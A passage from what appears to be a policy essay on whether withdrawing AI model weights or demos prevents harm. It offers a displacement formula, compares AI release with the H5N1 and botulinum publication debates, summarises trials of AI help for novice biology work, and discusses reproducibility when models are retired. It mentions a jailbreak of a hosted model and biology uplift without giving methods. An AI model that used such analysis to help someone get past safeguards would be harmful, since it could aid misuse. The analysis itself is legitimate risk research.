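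| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | Genetic sequence, for 14 months | A description of the toxin | The authors and the journal | At publication | Other laboratories | Probably little, since an antitoxin already worked |

Once people can download a model, the developer gains very little by reacting quickly. Microsoft's researchers acted within hours and Runway after almost two years, and copies stayed in circulation in both cases. Anthropic could close Fable 5 completely because it had never published the weights, and it could still have done so a year later.

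How much a developer closes is also a poor guide to how much harm it prevents. Meta and Google each closed a single web page, but the people most likely to believe a false answer were using that page. Anthropic closed everything, although it said other public models could find the same flaws that had worried officials.

### Estimating what a closure prevents

Suppose Heron's developer is thinking about closing the web page. It chooses one harm and estimates h, the share of that harm that comes through each route: the page, the API, downloaded copies and so on. For each route it would close, it then estimates s, the share of that route's harm that would continue by another route, such as a downloaded copy or a rival's model. The closure reduces the total harm by

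Σ h(1 − s),

where the sum covers only the closed routes. The two examples below use invented numbers.

| | Mistaken trust | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the harm that comes through the page (h) | 80% | 5% |
| Share of that harm that moves elsewhere (s) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Harm prevented | 0.80 × 0.9 = 72% | 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% |
| Harm remaining | 28% | 98% |

Most of the students who copy Heron's invented references use the page, and few of them would look for another model that makes the same mistakes. After the closure, 20% of the harm continues because it never came through the page, and another 8% moves elsewhere. People who use Heron for fraud mostly run their own copies, so the closure would prevent only 5% of the fraud even if every fraudster who used the page gave up.

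The value of s can change quickly. ChatGPT opened less than two weeks after Meta closed Galactica's demo. If a new chatbot raised s from 0.1 to 0.9 in the mistaken-trust example, closing Heron's page would prevent 8% of the harm instead of 72%.

For Fable 5, h was 100% because people could use the model only through a hosted service, so the reduction was 1 − s. If other public models could do everything the jailbreak allowed, s was close to 1, and even a complete closure prevented almost nothing.

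A developer that closes several routes at once has to estimate s for the combination. If the web page and the download page both close, someone who would have moved from the first to the second may give up or look for a copy elsewhere.

Harm may grow when it moves, although the formula treats its size as constant. A fraudster who switches to a private copy escapes the developer's filters and logs. A closure can also attract people who had shown no interest in the model before, as WizardLM-2's removal did on Reddit. In an extreme case s would exceed 1, and the closure would increase the harm.

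The formula also leaves out what honest users and the developer lose. A member of the Galactica team, quoted by Willison (2023), later said that one purpose of the demo was to learn what scientific questions people would ask a language model. The eight-person team was overstretched and released the demo without checks, relying on four disclaimers about hallucinations. Closing the demo stopped it from misleading people but also ended the team's chance to collect users' questions.

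### Evidence on how much harm moves elsewhere

Nobody has measured s for any of these cases, though download counts offer some clues. Downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 seem to have fallen by more than half after Runway's deletion, but this doesn't give a value for s, because people who moved to newer image generators can do the same harm with them. The counts also include all users, and those who make abuse images may have behaved quite differently from the rest.

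404 Media reported that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after banning them. Users moved 5,000 or more to Hugging Face, about a tenth of the total. They probably saved the most popular ones, which would account for more than a tenth of the harm.

The archivists also gave the uploaded files names such as "Test model", so that nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. To find a model, users had to enter its old name or address on a separate website that the archivists had built. A person who knew about that website lost access to very few of the saved models, while someone who was merely curious would probably find nothing. A single value of s would hide this difference, so a developer should estimate s separately for casual and determined users.

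### Skill and materials in biology

Someone who reads a paper about a dangerous virus would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make it, and much of that skill is hard to put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) argued in *Restricted Science* that the NSABB overlooked this when it first advised against publishing the H5N1 papers in full.

They point out that the methods section of a paper is usually a brief overview and rarely mentions how often the experiment failed. In one of their examples, the J. Craig Venter Institute reported in 2010 that it had created a self-replicating bacterial cell. The paper gave two sentences to a step that had failed for two years and had almost made the responsible scientist abandon the project. When a colleague later worked beside her with the same materials, she succeeded about 2,000 times and the colleague 20 times. In another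 case, a researcher who had spent six years in a New York virology laboratory could not repeat his own work after returning to Belgium.

Turning a laboratory result into a weapon takes further work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye describe Soviet weapons projects that took large teams between 5 and 20 years. They conclude that fears about the H5N1 papers seem exaggerated. They also conclude that the board, which had spoken only to the lead authors and various influenza experts, should have interviewed the scientists and technicians who did the experiments.

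These examples are good evidence that a beginner could not make a working virus by following a paper. They are weaker evidence that a government laboratory could not, because it can practise for years or hire someone with experience. They also aren't evidence about the risk of accidents, since a virus can escape and infect people without being a finished weapon.

Some of the paper's statistics are weaker evidence. The drug company Amgen could not reproduce 89% of the findings from 53 major cancer papers, but some of those findings may have failed to reproduce because they were wrong, whereas the altered H5N1 viruses existed and both teams had shown that they spread between ferrets.

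Using model weights requires no comparable practice. Someone with a copy of Heron can write fraudulent papers, make abusive images or break into a badly defended network entirely on a computer. The H5N1 comparison therefore understates how useful published weights are for doing this kind of harm.

The comparison is closer for a biological attack. Heron can explain a procedure and answer questions about it, but someone still has to carry it out in a laboratory. The weights would be more dangerous than a paper only if the model's help could make up for some of the training a beginner lacks.

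### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

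The participants worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the production of a virus. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how to do it, and participants had to work out which of the available materials they needed. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
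|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, those with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference to the main measure of success, which was completing the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, though among all participants a gap of this size would appear by chance about 6% of the time if AI had no effect, just above the usual 5% limit. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the figure was 2.5%. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

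Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on average through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it should count for less than the main result.

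Other observations may explain why AI helped so little. The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed exact genetic information, and beginners could not easily tell. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because videos can show hand movements that are hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have.

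The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had easier work than an attacker would, because they were given a laboratory and materials and practised separate skills without combining them into one project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and could work with others.

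The models' age matters more now. Participants used the best public models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but later models are much more capable. The companies had switched off their safety classifiers for the trial, so the models had roughly the same safeguards as a downloaded copy. Open models have trailed closed ones by two to seven months on general tests, so anyone can now download a model that is probably at least as good as those in the trial. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence about what a beginner could have done with such a model in 2025, but it can't show that weights published at the end of 2026 are safe.

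AI made a bigger difference to biology work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with language models got just over 17% of answers right, against about 5% for beginners with only the internet. The paper calls the AI group 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. On one test of long answers about virology, the group without AI scored slightly higher (0.582 against 0.534).

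Together, the two studies suggest that AI has helped beginners more with planning than with practical work. If so, the need for practical skill still offered some protection in 2025. People who have that skill but lack the knowledge to plan an experiment would be a greater worry, and neither study tested them.

### True findings and false answers

Galactica and Gemma caused trouble because they gave false answers, whereas the H5N1 findings were dangerous because they were true. The life-science cases therefore help little in deciding when to close a page that misleads people, although such closures seem to have worked better than closures made for other reasons.

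A developer can also repair a model that gives false answers, whereas nobody can make a true finding safe by repairing it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that publishing a faulty technology may let other researchers correct it. For example, an independent programmer could train Gemma to decline questions about crimes by named people and share the result. The repair would protect only people who used the new version, but nobody would have to wait for Google to make it.

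Redaction is also harder with a model. A journal can remove the methods from a paper and leave the conclusion, but a developer cannot delete Heron's knowledge of hacking from its weights, because that knowledge is spread through them along with everything else. The closest equivalent is leaving material out of the training data, but that has to happen much earlier and is less precise, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's remaining skill at hacking shows.

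Far more people have copies of Gemma than read the full H5N1 manuscripts before publication. The proposals for controlled access to those papers are therefore useful precedents only for weights that a developer has not yet published.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The argument that publication helps defenders comes largely from computer security. When someone publishes a software flaw, the maker can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers were using this argument to defend publishing their models. Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated GPT-2, told them that computer-security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI had held its model back for several months.

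Shevlane and Dafoe ask how much a publication would help each side. Attackers gain only if they could not have obtained the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. The same applies to defenders, but they also need an effective defence that people can afford to adopt. Fields differ greatly in this respect:

- **Software.** Repairs are often quick to make and easy to distribute.
- **Pathogens.** Scientists may be unable to develop a vaccine even when they understand a virus well. HIV is an example.
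- **Locks.** In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.
- **Nuclear weapons.** Instructions for enriching uranium do not help anyone build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to locks than to software, because the weaknesses it exploits can be hard to fix. For example, criminals had used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by their voices. No update can fix that habit, and few people would want to give it up. Software that detects fake voices might require companies to monitor calls, and attackers can train their own systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make people less secure in a significant fraction of cases.

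The paper's reasoning still applies to impersonation and propaganda, but it predates AI models that are good at finding software flaws. Defenders can repair those flaws, so publication may help them more in this area than the paper suggests, though not everyone receives the repairs.

A published flaw is no longer useful against users who have installed a repair, but a published model can keep finding new flaws for both attackers and defenders. Its long-term effect depends on which side acts on those flaws faster. Commey's calculations about delay depend on a similar comparison.

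Published knowledge matters most to people who can use it but could not have discovered it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This group is much larger for weights than it was for the H5N1 papers, because running a model takes little skill but few people can afford to train one. Publishing weights is therefore riskier than publishing a paper that describes how to train them, but it also benefits many more defenders.

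They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish something similar, and propose that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The formula above instead takes other developers' decisions as fixed, because s includes harm that moves to their models. That assumption is right for predicting the effect of one closure, but it is a poor basis for an industry rule.

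Secrecy can also hurt defenders, as it did in the botulinum case. The Californian researchers withheld both the bacterium and its genetic sequence. GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reported that Andreas Rummel, who studied the toxin at Hannover Medical School, had repeatedly asked for the sequence. A scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute wished the institute had received the information two years earlier, because it "could have had a jump on things."

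The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention waited two years for the bacterium and then found that the antitoxin in the government's stockpile worked, according to GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). Arnon had defended the original papers in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* as important for diagnosing, treating and controlling botulism. They were important, but they did not contain what other scientists needed to test the antitoxin. Giving the bacterium to one trusted government laboratory at the start could have shown whether the antitoxin worked, which was the most urgent question, without telling the public anything more.

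Weights can help defenders more directly than a paper can. When Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, a published description of the model would not have been enough.

### The case for leaving weights public

Honest users may lose more than attackers when a developer deletes weights. The formula also applies to benefits, where h is the share of the benefit that comes through a route and s is the share that continues elsewhere. A university that respects licences may stop using a model after its official page disappears, while a fraudster downloads an unofficial copy. In that case s is lower for the benefit than for the harm, so the deletion removes more of the benefit than of the harm.

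Science is one of the clearest beneficiaries of public weights, because other researchers may need the same model to check a result. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when that model exists only on a company's servers. They searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published between 2022 and March 2026 for named language models. The 50 most common models had 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers.

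Commercial hosted models accounted for 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models for 12.2%. In 41.6% of the mentions, the company had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Only 2.9% of the mentions concerned a model that was gone when the paper came out, so most of the papers could be repeated at first. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it appeared afterwards.

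The problem may be larger. Wolfrath and colleagues found no retirement date for GPT-4o, which more than 1,300 papers used, so those papers did not count towards the 41.6%. Companies also change hosted models without telling users, so a scientist who repeats an experiment may get a different result from a model with the same name.

Not every model used in a paper has to stay available indefinitely. If a study reported that GPT-4 passed a medical examination in 2023, readers may care more about what current models can do. The loss is more serious when doctors rely on a method tested with one model, because nobody can investigate an unexpected result once that model is no longer available.

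Wolfrath and colleagues assumed that open-weight models are never retired. This is a little too optimistic, because a developer can delete the official page and leave researchers with only unofficial copies. They recommend using open-weight models for work that others must be able to repeat for years, and storing the weights with the article in a permanent archive. Researchers kept comparing new scientific models with Galactica after Meta closed its demo, which shows that even an unpopular model can remain useful in this way.

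A permanent archive would also preserve a copy that the developer could not take back. This hardly matters for Galactica, because newer models are better at writing fake science. For a model with a rare and dangerous ability, an archive could check applicants as IBBIS does, or keep the weights on its own computers and let scientists send the model their questions. With the second option, the archive would have to pay for those computers even if only a few people a year wanted to use the model.
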